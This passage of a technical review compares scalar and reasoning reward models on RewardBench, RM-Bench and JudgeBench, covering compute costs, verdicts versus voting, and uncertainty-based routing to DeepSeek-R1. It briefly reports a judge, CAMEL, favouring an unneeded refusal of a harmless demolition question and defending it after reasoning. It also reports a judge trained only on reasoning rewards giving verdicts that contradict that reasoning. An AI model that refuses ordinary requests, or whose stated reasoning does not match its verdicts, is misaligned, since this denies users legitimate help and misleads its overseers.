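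Factual questions often don't have steps that a judge can check. To build the chat section of RM-Bench, Liu and colleagues removed prompts unrelated to factual knowledge and had a language model insert false statements into correct answers. That section therefore mostly tests whether the judge knows the facts, as does the knowledge section of JudgeBench. Reasoning can help a judge apply a fact it has learned. In one comparison, CAMEL's quick verdict favored an answer that confused two kinds of crystal defect, and its reasoning caught the mistake. But if the judge never learned the fact, or learned it wrongly, reasoning gives it no way to correct the error.

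Research on language models in general has found a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, who found large gains from reasoning mainly on mathematical and symbolic tasks. On knowledge and common-sense tasks, reasoning helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

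RewardBench's ordinary chat section is an exception, with a gain of 6.3 points. Some of this gain may come from making up for a poorly trained quick verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model's quick verdict scores only 88.1% there, below the smaller version's 90.9%, while many older scalar models score above 95%.

### A scalar model trained on more data

Reward models that reason often beat scalar ones in published comparisons, but this doesn't mean that scalar models are inherently less accurate. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a series of scalar models with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, has the same base model as the larger F/S-RM and averages 83.2% on the three benchmarks, compared with 77.6% for F/S-RM's quick verdicts and 84.2% for its reasoned ones.

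F/S-RM's average scores give more weight to sections with more comparisons, whereas Skywork's weight all sections equally. With sections weighted equally, F/S-RM with reasoning scores 90.9% on RewardBench, 85.9% on RM-Bench and 75.7% on JudgeBench, and its average across the three is still 84.2%. Skywork scores 93.7%, 82.6% and 73.4% on the same benchmarks.

Skywork's advantage over F/S-RM's quick verdict probably comes largely from its data, although the two also differ in output format. Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public datasets and trained Skywork on 26 million of them, 1,300 times as many as F/S-RM used. The Skywork paper gives the 26 million figure consistently, although Wu and colleagues report 20 million.

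The researchers prepared the data in two stages. In the first, human annotators checked comparisons using search engines, language models and code execution. The researchers then trained a reward model, found the human-checked comparisons it predicted wrongly or with low confidence, and retrieved similar ones from the unchecked pool. Several language models labeled these, with human-labeled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million comparisons.

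In the second stage, which was automatic, the researchers trained a separate reward model only on human-checked comparisons. They kept a public comparison if its original label agreed with this model and with either the language-model judges or the best reward model from the first stage.

Checking the comparisons mattered more than adding more of them. In an earlier version of the experiment, training on 12 million additional unchecked comparisons did not improve the starting model. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Labels from the full first-stage procedure agreed with the human-checked labels on 93% of objective comparisons, while labels from language models alone agreed on 75%.

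Skywork's training did involve some reasoning, because the models that labeled its data included OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons before answering, and later models that could search the web. That reasoning took place once, during labeling, and the scalar model learned from the results. F/S-RM needed far fewer labels but has to reason again for each new comparison.

On JudgeBench, despite its extra training data, Skywork scores 67.3% on reasoning puzzles and 73.8% on coding, well below the 77.6% and 81.0% that F/S-RM scores when it reasons. The two tie at 82.1% in mathematics. Skywork leads on knowledge, 70.1% to 61.9%, which suggests that a judge that lacks the relevant facts benefits more from training data than from reasoning.

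OpenAI's o3-mini shows a similar pattern. Raising its reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 69.4% to 89.8% on puzzles and from 83.3% to 100% on JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge. The best Skywork model trained on the same 26 million comparisons, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, scored 76.6% on knowledge without reasoning.

That Llama model averages 89.7% on the three benchmarks, 5.5 points above F/S-RM with reasoning. The Llama and Qwen versions differ by 6.5 points, which shows how much the choice of base model can matter, but the reason for the gap is unclear. Benchmark prompts in the training data are one possible cause, although the researchers removed every training comparison that shared a run of 13 words or word pieces with a benchmark prompt, and a stricter check found no more contamination.

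Zhu and colleagues report that CAMEL beats the best earlier model by 3.2 points, but they compare it with a scalar model that averages 79.7% and omit the Skywork-Reward-V2 series from their results table. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had already reached 83.2% in 2025, slightly above the 82.9% that CAMEL scores when it always reasons. The table also lists the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 at 73.1% on RM-Bench, while Wu and colleagues list it at 79.1%.

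### Do scalar models win on easy cases?

Wu and colleagues justify combining scalar and generative verdicts partly by claiming that scalar models are more accurate on easy cases and generative models on hard ones. Their evidence comes from RM-Bench, whose difficulty levels reflect the style of the answers.

| Model | Type | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen2-7B | Scalar | 90.7% | 69.7% | 34.5% |
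| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Generative, not trained as a judge | 73.8% | 63.4% | 45.9% |
| Branch-and-rethink model, 14B | Generative, trained to reason | 92.0% | 88.1% | 77.6% |

The first two models score about 90% on the easy level and below chance on the hard one, so their high scores on the easy level come partly from a preference for long, formatted answers. On the hard level, the older Skywork model scores 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Style seems to have the most influence where errors are difficult to spot in one pass.

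The newer models don't fit the claimed division. The branch-and-rethink model reasons before judging but scores higher than the first two scalar models on the easy level. Skywork-Reward-V2 doesn't reason but leads at all three levels. Training data appears to matter at least as much as the type of model.

In F/S-RM's own results, accuracy varies unusually little with difficulty. From the easy level to the hard one, its 8-billion-parameter version scores 79.4%, 80.1% and 81.5% with quick verdicts, and 89.5%, 87.8% and 87.4% with reasoned ones. Reasoning added most on the easy level (10.1 points) and least on the hard level (5.9 points), the opposite of what would be expected from Wu and colleagues' argument.

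The test setup could explain the flat scores. The F/S-RM paper's RM-Bench counts add up to 7,962 judgments, or six per prompt. If the model judged each pair in both orders, as the paper's counts for the other benchmarks suggest, the test covered three of the nine style combinations. Those may have been the three in which both answers have the same style, so style could neither help nor mislead the model. The fairest comparison for F/S-RM's 85.9% on RM-Bench would then be the 85.7% that the Qwen version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores on the normal level, and the two would be practically tied.

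### When the quick verdict was right and the reasoned one wrong

Reasoning also turns some correct verdicts into wrong ones. Wu and colleagues compared the two verdicts of their 8-billion-parameter model on every judgment.

| Benchmark | Both right | Only the reasoned verdict right | Only the quick verdict right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 80.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 1.1% |
| RM-Bench | 76.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% | 7.8% |
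| JudgeBench | 46.4% | 25.7% | 18.1% | 9.7% |

Wu and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes overthinks easy comparisons, or that superficial features of its own reasoning mislead it. They add that choosing the correct verdict whenever either one is correct would raise accuracy to 98.9%, 92.2% and 90.3%, and see this as room for better selection methods.

Many of these cases are probably luck, though. A coin flip would be right on half of the comparisons that the reasoned verdict gets wrong, while on RM-Bench the quick verdict was right on only 35% of them. Replacing the quick verdict with a coin flip would raise the ceiling from 92.2% to about 94%, even though a coin flip could not improve the judge. On JudgeBench, the quick verdict was right on 65% of the comparisons that the reasoned verdict got wrong, the same as its accuracy on the whole benchmark, but at that rate many of its correct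 answers could still be guesses.

RewardBench offers better evidence that reasoning can reduce accuracy, because the quick verdict was right in 86% of the cases where the reasoned verdict was wrong. But some of the quick verdict's success may come from shortcuts. Wu and colleagues note that in RewardBench's mathematics problems, the preferred answer often puts its result in a box, while the rejected one puts it after an "Answer" heading. A model could use that difference to choose the preferred answer without checking the mathematics.

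Random variation in the reasoning is another possible cause. Some judges also reason without reaching a clear verdict. When Wu and colleagues skipped the supervised stage of training, their 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.1% on JudgeBench with reasoning, partly because it often gave no clear verdict. It scored 69.4% when they included that stage.

A judge can also reason badly because its training rewarded only correct verdicts. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that multiplying the reward for a correct verdict by a score for sound reasoning, with nothing else changed, raised a 14-billion-parameter judge's average from 76.8% to 82.9%. When training rewarded only the reasoning, the judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning.

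Reasoning can also reinforce a mistaken first verdict. In one of CAMEL's comparisons, a user asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. One answer refuses, and the other explains permits, asbestos checks and hiring a demolition company. CAMEL's quick verdict favored the refusal. When Zhu and colleagues made it reason, it described the second answer as seemingly helpful but treated "destroy" as a possible sign of bad intent, and its verdict stayed the same. Reasoning did correct a similar mistake in another comparison, where CAMEL first favored a refusal to explain how to make a weapon in the video game Minecraft. It changed its verdict after reasoning that the request concerned only the game.

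### Tasks for which reasoning is worth trying

These recommendations concern accuracy alone and assume a judge trained to reason.

| Type of comparison | Worth trying? | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with steps to verify | Yes | Whether the judge can solve similar problems itself |
| Code | Yes | Whether running the code would settle the matter |
| Logic puzzles | Yes | Whether the judge finishes its reasoning within the token limit |
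| Factual knowledge | Usually not | Whether better training data would help more |
| Clear safety cases | Rarely | How often the quick verdict is wrong |
| Harmless requests with alarming wording | Possibly | Whether reasoning corrects unnecessary refusals or defends them |
| Everyday chat and matters of taste | Only after a test | Whether reasoned verdicts agree better with the intended users |
| Answers that differ greatly in length or formatting | Yes, if the quick verdict favors style | Whether a scalar model with better training data resists style as well |

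## What a reasoned verdict costs

Reasoning can make a judge more accurate and still not be worth the extra resources. Researchers report those resources as generated tokens, arithmetic operations, waiting time or money, and the size of the difference depends heavily on which measure they use. A reasoned verdict may take twice as many operations as a quick one but a thousand times as many generated tokens.

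### Four measures of the same comparison

An 8-billion-parameter judge might read a prompt of 1,006 tokens, the length Wu and colleagues give for RM-Bench, and write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. That amount of reasoning is realistic, since Zhu and colleagues found that RM-R1-DeepSeek-32B, a version of RM-R1 built on a DeepSeek model, writes about 900 tokens per judgment on RewardBench and 1,100 on RM-Bench.

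| Measure | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 1 | About 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic operations | 16 trillion | 32 trillion | 2 |
| Waiting time | 0.117 seconds | 27.0 seconds | 230 |
| Money, at assumed prices | $0.001 | $0.005 | 5 |

The times are for the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM, which may have written somewhat fewer than 1,000 tokens. The prices are based on assumed provider rates of $1 per million tokens read and $4 per million written.

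The operation counts come from a common approximation, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) also uses. For each token, a model with N parameters does about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter:

Operations ≈ 2 × N × (tokens read + tokens written)

Reading the prompt therefore takes about 16 trillion operations, and writing the reasoning takes another 16 trillion. This approximation leaves out attention, the step in which each token draws on the tokens before it. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) count attention separately in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*. Attention adds only a few percent here, but its share grows with the length of the text.

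The price of a verdict depends on who runs the model. Providers usually charge by the token, with a higher price for output. Developers who rent their own graphics processors (GPUs) pay by the hour, so their cost per verdict depends on how much work each GPU does in that time. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) uses one formula to compare operations, money and time, multiplying an answer's output tokens by the model's parameter count raised to a power γ. Setting γ to 1 gives the comparison in operations, about 0.7 approximates token prices, and about 0.5 approximates waiting time when larger models run on more GPUs. By this formula, a token from a 70-billion-parameter judge takes 8.75 times as many operations as one from an 8-billion-parameter judge, but costs only about 4.6 times as much and takes about 3 times as long.

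### Why writing takes so much longer than reading

A model can read all the tokens of a prompt in parallel, so the GPU can load the model's weights from memory once for the whole prompt. But the model has to write its reasoning one token at a time, and the GPU must load the weights again for each token. A model with 8 billion parameters at two bytes each has 16 gigabytes of weights, which an Nvidia A100 takes about 8 milliseconds to load. The arithmetic for one token would take only about 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the arithmetic units are mostly idle while the model writes.

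Wu and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model took 94.3 milliseconds to produce its first token of reasoning when it reread the prompt, and 35.5 milliseconds when it reused stored results from the first reading. Processing the entire prompt took less than three times as long as processing a single new token. At 35.5 milliseconds per token, a 27-second judgment would contain about 760 tokens. That time per token is more than four times the 8-millisecond minimum, so faster software could probably shorten the wait considerably.

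| F/S-RM | Quick verdict | Reasoned verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 46.5 milliseconds | 21.5 seconds | 462 |
| 8 billion parameters | 117 milliseconds | 27.0 seconds | 230 |

The quick times are typical of one-pass scoring. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, gives 48.1 milliseconds for a scalar model called QRM.

Wu and colleagues don't state the batch size (how many comparisons the GPU handled at once) for the times in this table. In a separate test on one A100 with a batch size of 1, reasoned verdicts from the larger model took 21.2 seconds on RewardBench, 25.1 on RM-Bench and 32.1 on JudgeBench. The average of 26.1 seconds is close to the 27.0-second figure, which probably also comes from judging one comparison at a time.

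Batching would shrink the time ratio, because a GPU that writes many judgments together produces one token for each of them every time it loads the weights. A quick verdict gains much less, because reading a long prompt already keeps the arithmetic units busy. With perfect batching, the time ratio would approach the ratio of operations, which is about 2 in this example. In real systems it stays higher, partly because the stored results for each judgment take up memory.

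Montgomery and colleagues timed a 32-billion-parameter model writing solutions to competition problems on an Nvidia H100, using vLLM, which batches automatically. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, so the extra three added only 15 seconds. But 128 solutions took 5,514 seconds, or 43 seconds each, and beyond 16 solutions the total time grew nearly in proportion to their number. Batching therefore cut the GPU time per solution to about a sixth. Shorter texts such as judgments take up less memory, so they may allow larger batches and reduce the time per text further. However, batching doesn't shorten the wait for any single verdict, which matters if a user is waiting for the reply.

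### A case where the gap is only twofold

In *Learning What Matters* (April 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues timed seven reward models for images and text, each with about 7 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H20. The three generative models took 0.40 to 0.52 GPU hours to judge the whole VL-RewardBench benchmark, 1.5 to 2.4 times as long as the three existing scalar models, which took 0.22 to 0.27. Images take many tokens to read, which slows both kinds of model, and some generative judges write only a short critique. The paper doesn't give output lengths, so it is unclear how much each factor affects the ratio.

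The seventh model, VL-MDR, took 0.22 GPU hours. It chooses criteria to suit the question, as many reasoning judges do, but without writing them down. One output layer reads the hidden state at the end of the question and picks the three most relevant of 21 fixed criteria, such as object location or harmful content. Two more layers score the answer on each criterion and set the criterion's weight. The reward is the weighted sum:

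Reward = α₁ · σ(s₁) + α₂ · σ(s₂) + α₃ · σ(s₃)

Here s is the score on a criterion, α is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The extra layers increase the model's size by 0.25%. VL-MDR averaged 71.8% across the benchmark's three sections, matching UnifiedReward-Think, the best of the generative models, at 42% of the cost. When both were trained on the same 200,000 comparisons, a plain scalar model averaged 60.9% and VL-MDR averaged 70.0%.

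A model can therefore get some of the benefit of choosing criteria without writing out its reasoning. But VL-MDR needed training data in which three much larger models had labeled the relevant criteria, and it can't apply criteria outside its list. On a second benchmark, it beat UnifiedReward-Think in mathematics, 78.2% to 65.8%, but lost in code, 45.2% to 57.7%.

### The cost of judging answers in training

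Small differences per comparison add up in reinforcement learning. Suppose a developer has 20,000 prompts and the policy writes eight answers to each. A pointwise scalar model has to produce 160,000 scores. A generative judge that compares every pair of answers makes 28 comparisons per prompt, or 560,000 in total. At 1,000 tokens per comparison, it writes 560 million tokens. Running every comparison in both orders to check for position bias would double that to 1.12 billion.

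The times below assume one GPU, one judgment at a time and the speeds of the 8-billion-parameter F/S-RM. They are somewhat too high for pointwise judging, because its prompts contain only one answer.

| Method | Judgments | Tokens written | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer alone, scalar score | 160,000 | None | 5 |
| Every pair, quick verdict | 560,000 | 560,000 | 18 |
| Seven pairs per prompt, reasoned | 140,000 | 140 million | 1,050 |
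| Each answer alone, reasoned | 160,000 | 160 million | 1,200 |
| Every pair, reasoned | 560,000 | 560 million | 4,200 |

If batching cut the compute needed for writing to a sixth, as it did for Montgomery and colleagues, the last figure would fall to about 700 hours. These totals cover only judging, and a training run also involves generating the answers and updating the policy.

Reasoning about each answer separately cuts the written tokens by 71%, but the judge can no longer compare two answers directly. Comparing one of the eight answers with each of the other seven cuts the tokens by 75%, but the verdicts show only which answers are better or worse than that reference answer. If the reference is the best of the eight, the other seven all get the same result. A knockout tournament also takes seven comparisons, but it reveals little about the answers that lose early. This limitation matters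 less in best-of-N selection, which needs only a winner, than in RLOO or GRPO, which need a reward for every answer.

A judge like DeepSeek-GRM, which reads all the answers together and scores each one, would need only 20,000 judgments. Even at 4,000 tokens each, that comes to 80 million tokens, although judging eight answers at once may be harder than judging two.

Using fewer comparisons can also lower the quality of the selection. *Flash-BoN* (2026) tested this in image generation under a fixed time budget. Comparing every pair did worse than pointwise scoring at small budgets, because the comparisons used time that could have gone into generating more images, but it caught up at larger ones. Knockout selection, which makes fewer comparisons, did worse at every budget.

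### More answers or better judging?

In best-of-N selection, money spent on judging could instead buy more answers. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, tested which is the better use of a fixed amount of compute. They used one model both to write solutions and to check them in writing, and compared this with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no judge. They measured compute in units of one solution:

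C = S × (1 + λV)

S is the number of solutions, V is the number of written checks per solution, and λ is the length of a check relative to a solution. Voting uses no written checks, so V is zero and the formula gives S. The formula counts the tokens models write, but not the tokens they read.

Earlier studies had compared judging with voting at an equal number of solutions, which leaves out most of the compute. With 32 checks per solution, a trained 8-billion-parameter Llama judge matched voting with a quarter as many solutions. But its checks were twice as long as its solutions, so if generating a solution takes one unit of compute, generating and checking it takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units. Eight checked solutions would take 520 units, about 16 times as much as voting over 32 solutions.

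At equal compute, voting outperformed checking until the budget became large. The table shows how much more compute checking needed to match voting, and how much more it used to achieve its reported gain over voting's best result.

| Model | Problems | To match voting | For the gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH (competition problems) | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
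| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AIME 2024 (harder competition problems) | 16× | 256× | Almost double |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Not given | 256× | 2.5% |

For the smaller Llama model on MATH, voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions, and checking matched its accuracy only with roughly the compute needed to generate 1,000 solutions. Some of the gains are also too small to be certain. The GPQA test used 64 problems, so a 2.5% gain is one or two problems.

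Better judges should make checking worthwhile at smaller budgets, because a judge trained to check solutions needed up to 16 times less compute than an untrained one to reach the same accuracy. Singhi and colleagues also estimated how to divide a growing budget between solutions and checks once checking is worthwhile. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, a developer would generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

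These results show when reasoned checking beats voting, but not when it beats a scalar score. Montgomery and colleagues compared reasoned checking with scalar scoring on AIME 2025, using solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter model. The judges were a scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters and Heimdall, a generative judge with 32 billion. With 32 solutions per problem, choosing the solution with the highest scalar score gave 60.8% accuracy, worse than the 66.6% from voting. Combining scores with voting gave 69.1%. The combined method groups solutions by final answer, averages the scores in each group and penalizes small groups, so one high score can't easily outweigh a large majority.

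Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar model took 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, 2% of the number needed to write them. One written check of each solution by Heimdall took 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations, about 76 times as many as scoring. The gap in time was larger, with scoring taking 1.66 seconds and two written checks of each solution taking 3,424 seconds. Much of the difference arises because Heimdall is about 21 times the size of the scalar model, so these figures overstate the computation and time that reasoning itself adds.

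With two checks per solution, Heimdall became the better choice above 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes per problem. About 24 minutes is enough either to score 32 solutions or to check eight of them twice. With one check per solution, Heimdall never caught up, even with 128 solutions.

Montgomery and colleagues report that below the crossover, at 13.8 minutes, the scalar method led by 15.3 points. By their timings, however, Heimdall had time only to check a single solution twice, so it apparently had no alternatives to choose from, while the scalar method had time for 16 solutions. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

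Scoring can take even less compute. *HSRM* (2026) describes a small scorer that reads the hidden states the answering model has already computed, so it doesn't have to process the text again. On GSM8K, it matched a 7-billion-parameter scorer when the answering models were larger, while using roughly 100,000 times fewer operations per solution. It requires access to those hidden states, which providers of closed models don't usually offer.

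### When extra judging helps

The best way to divide compute between generating answers and judging them varies. Iyengar compared one judge call per answer with a majority vote over nine calls, each to one of eight language models picked at random. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the extra calls changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. On GPQA, they added 1.2 points with four answers to choose from, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64.

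The difference lies in how often the judges make the same mistakes. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote often repeated the mistake. Nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of right ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. Iyengar recommends measuring this overlap on a small set of labeled problems before dividing the budget. When he adapted Singhi and colleagues' scaling rule to these judges, it came within 0.05 points of the best possible division on MATH-500 but fell 1.2 points short on GPQA.

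*Selecting or Solving?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, found that the judge was sometimes more accurate when it answered the question itself than when it chose among another model's answers. Answering also took less compute, because the judge didn't have to read the candidates. Where voting was already close to the best result any selection could achieve, judging didn't help and sometimes lowered accuracy. Judging helped mainly when voting left room for improvement and the judge was clearly stronger than the answering model and came from a different model family.

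A developer can also use cheap scores to decide which answers deserve an expensive check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, work out the best policy for a search that continues until an answer passes. Writing and scoring an answer costs a, and checking it costs b. If h is the probability that an answer with a given score will pass, the policy checks the answer only when h exceeds a threshold τ, which satisfies

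b × (average of h − τ over all answers, counting negative values as zero) = τ × a

The expected total cost is then b/τ. Suppose writing and scoring an answer costs 1 and checking it costs 10. One answer in five has a high score and a 60% chance of passing, and the rest have a 5% chance. The threshold τ is then 0.4, so the policy checks only high-scoring answers, at an expected cost of 25. Checking every answer would cost about 69.

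Developers don't usually know these probabilities, so Dughmi and colleagues designed an algorithm that assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. It gradually generates more answers and checks the highest-scoring ones. On problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, it cost 2.9 times less in mathematics and 5.5 times less in programming than the cheapest fixed policy that also always succeeded. Its checks compared answers with a known solution or ran hidden tests, so an answer that passed counted as correct. A reasoned verdict can be wrong, so using a judge for these checks could end the search on a wrong answer.

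## Using two models: sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

A small reward model can judge every comparison quickly and pass only the uncertain ones to a stronger judge that reasons. In 2025, Xu and colleagues built such a system, which they called a router, from an 8-billion-parameter pairwise scalar model and DeepSeek-R1. They tested whether choosing comparisons by the small model's uncertainty works better than sending the same number at random.

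### How the router works

The small model is based on Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues trained it on HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of 7,118 human preferences between two answers, holding back 352 for validation. Each preference has a strength from 1 to 3. They multiplied the loss by this number during training, so a strong preference counts three times as much as a slight one.

For a new comparison, the small model outputs two numbers in one pass: p, the estimated difference in reward between the two answers, and u, the uncertainty. It judges the answers in both orders, and the router averages the results. If u is at or below the threshold, the sign of p decides which answer wins. If u is higher, the router sends DeepSeek-R1 the prompt, both answers and six criteria such as correctness and safety, but not the small model's verdict. DeepSeek-R1, which had no extra training as a judge, writes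 out its reasoning, then names the better answer or declares a tie.

The threshold controls the cost by setting how many comparisons go to the stronger judge. On RM-Bench, a threshold of 1.45 sends 2% of them and a threshold of 1.30 sends 44%. The quick verdict alone settles the rest, and their share is called the exit rate.

### Uncertainty that a better judge can and cannot resolve

Suppose the small model gives each answer a 50% chance of being better in two comparisons. The first is between two programs, one of which has a bug. The small model saw little code in training, but a stronger judge could find the bug. The second is between two poems, and readers split 55 to 45 over which they prefer, so even a perfect judge would disagree with 45% of readers.

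Statisticians call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic, and uncertainty from real disagreement or chance aleatoric. Peale, Devic and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Routing via Uncertainty Decomposition*, turn the distinction into a rule for spending money. They split the small model's expected error into a part that an ideal judge would remove and a part that would remain:

Cost of keeping the quick verdict = irreducible error + reducible error

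Cost of sending the comparison = irreducible error + price of the call

Sending a comparison to the stronger judge is worthwhile only when the reducible error is large enough to justify the cost of the call. If an ideal judge would be wrong about the programs 5% of the time, sending that comparison removes 45 points of expected error, while sending the poems removes 5. A developer who wants each call to remove more than 10 points should send only the programs. Peale and colleagues add the option of giving no verdict when the irreducible error is high.

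Distinguishing the two kinds of error made a large difference on synthetic data but little on three real datasets of images and sentence pairs with several human labels per item, where the two tended to rise together. Once the small model's stated confidence matched its accuracy, sending the cases with the most total uncertainty to the stronger model worked almost as well. None of the datasets involved reward models, so it is unclear how much the distinction matters for preferences.

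### Measuring distance from the training data

Xu and colleagues want u to capture only epistemic uncertainty, so they use SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process), a method from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020). SNGP makes two changes to the network so that it can estimate how far a new input lies from the training data.

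The first change, spectral normalization, limits how much a layer can stretch the distances between its inputs. This helps keep distances between hidden states meaningful. Xu and colleagues apply it only to the last block of the network.

The other change replaces the usual output layer. The new layer turns the hidden state h into a list of D = 4,096 features, then combines them into a raw preference g with learned weights β:

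φ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(Wh + b)

g = φ(h) · β

W and b are random numbers that stay fixed. Comparisons with similar hidden states get similar features, and those with distant hidden states get nearly unrelated ones. After training, one more pass over the training comparisons builds a matrix Σ, which records the features that the data covered:

Σ⁻¹ = τI + w₁φ₁φ₁ᵀ + w₂φ₂φ₂ᵀ + …, where wᵢ = σ(pᵢ) · (1 − σ(pᵢ))

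Here I is the identity matrix and τ is a small constant, 0.001. For a new comparison, the model then computes

u = √(1 + λ · φ(h)ᵀΣφ(h)), with λ = 10

p = g / u

As a simplified case, suppose the only relevant training data is n comparisons with exactly the same features as the new one, each with a weight w of 0.2. Then φ(h)ᵀΣφ(h) is about 1/(0.2n). With 50 such comparisons, u is about 1.41, so the new comparison would go to the judge if the threshold were 1.40. With 100, u falls to about 1.22 and the quick verdict is kept. Dividing by u weakens the preference but can't change its sign.

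Because of the weights, u depends on more than distance. A training comparison in which the model favors neither response has a weight of 0.25, and one with p = 3 has a weight of about 0.05. Clear-cut training comparisons therefore lower the uncertainty of similar new ones less than close comparisons do.

SNGP runs one model once, whereas common alternatives run several models or one model several times. The new layer adds about 34 million multiplications per comparison, while the model uses about 8 billion for each token it processes. The SNGP model's accuracy was 0.4 points lower on RewardBench and 0.7 points lower on RM-Bench than an ordinary pairwise model's when both were trained on the same data.

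As intended, u is higher on average for both benchmarks than for HelpSteer2 comparisons, but its rank correlation with accuracy is weak (−0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench). *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022) recommends giving equal importance to distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary, where a model switches from one answer to the other. Xu and colleagues' gate uses only u, and they did not compare it with a gate based on the margin, which requires no extra computation.

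### Why scores for single answers cause trouble

Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of estimate doesn't suit pointwise Bradley-Terry models, because preferences don't fix the level of the scores. One model might score two answers 2.0 and 0.5, and another might score them 7.0 and 5.5. The models agree completely about the preference, but a developer who measured uncertainty by how much their scores differ would find a five-point gap on each answer, and more training data would not remove it.

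The argument applies only to the uncertainty of single scores. The two scores differ by 1.5 in both models, so disagreement about differences would still be informative. Researchers also estimate the uncertainty of reward models in several other ways, and *RewardUQ* (2026) offers a framework for ranking these methods by accuracy and calibration together.

### Results against random routing

Any router that calls a better judge should gain accuracy, so the gain alone says little about the gate. Random routing provides a baseline. If a fraction f of comparisons goes to the judge at random, the expected accuracy is

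Accuracy = small model's accuracy + f × (judge's accuracy − small model's accuracy)

On RM-Bench, this predicts 76.9% accuracy when 44.1% of comparisons go to the judge, and the measured accuracy was 77.1%. A useful gate has to be more accurate than this prediction when it sends the same share of comparisons to the judge.

| Benchmark | Share sent | Accuracy, uncertain cases sent | Accuracy, random cases sent | Time, uncertain | Time, random |
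|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s | 208 s |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 540 s | 361 s |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s | 541 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s | 1,093 s |
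| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% | 2,200 s | 1,979 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s | 2,615 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s | 5,642 s |

At the largest budget, the router achieved 86% of the judge's advantage over the small model on RewardBench while sending the judge 42.5% of the comparisons. On RM-Bench, it achieved 69% of the advantage while sending 44.1%. In RewardBench's ordinary chat section, the router scored 98.3%, above both the small model (95.8%) and DeepSeek-R1 (95.5%). It can outperform both because they make some different mistakes, though its lead is about ten comparisons.

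But random routing is a weak baseline because it ignores the subject. DeepSeek-R1's advantage on RM-Bench is 36 points in mathematics and 34 in code, but 10 in chat and 1 in safety. Mathematics and code supply 757 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts. A rule that sent DeepSeek-R1 random comparisons from only those two subjects would score about 81.5%, compared with 81.9% for the router with the same number of calls. At the two smaller budgets in the table, the rule would also score within half a point of the router. The small model learned from general human preferences, so u may mostly reflect whether a comparison involves mathematics or code. Testing the gate within each subject, with the same number of calls, would show whether it does more than pick out those two subjects.

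The gate also misses many errors caused by style, apparently because elaborate wrong answers mislead the small model without making it uncertain. The router recovered 94% of the judge's advantage on RM-Bench's easy level, but only 60% on the hard level, where the wrong answer is the more elaborate one. Its accuracy on the hard level was 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for DeepSeek-R1.

### Why uncertain cases take longer

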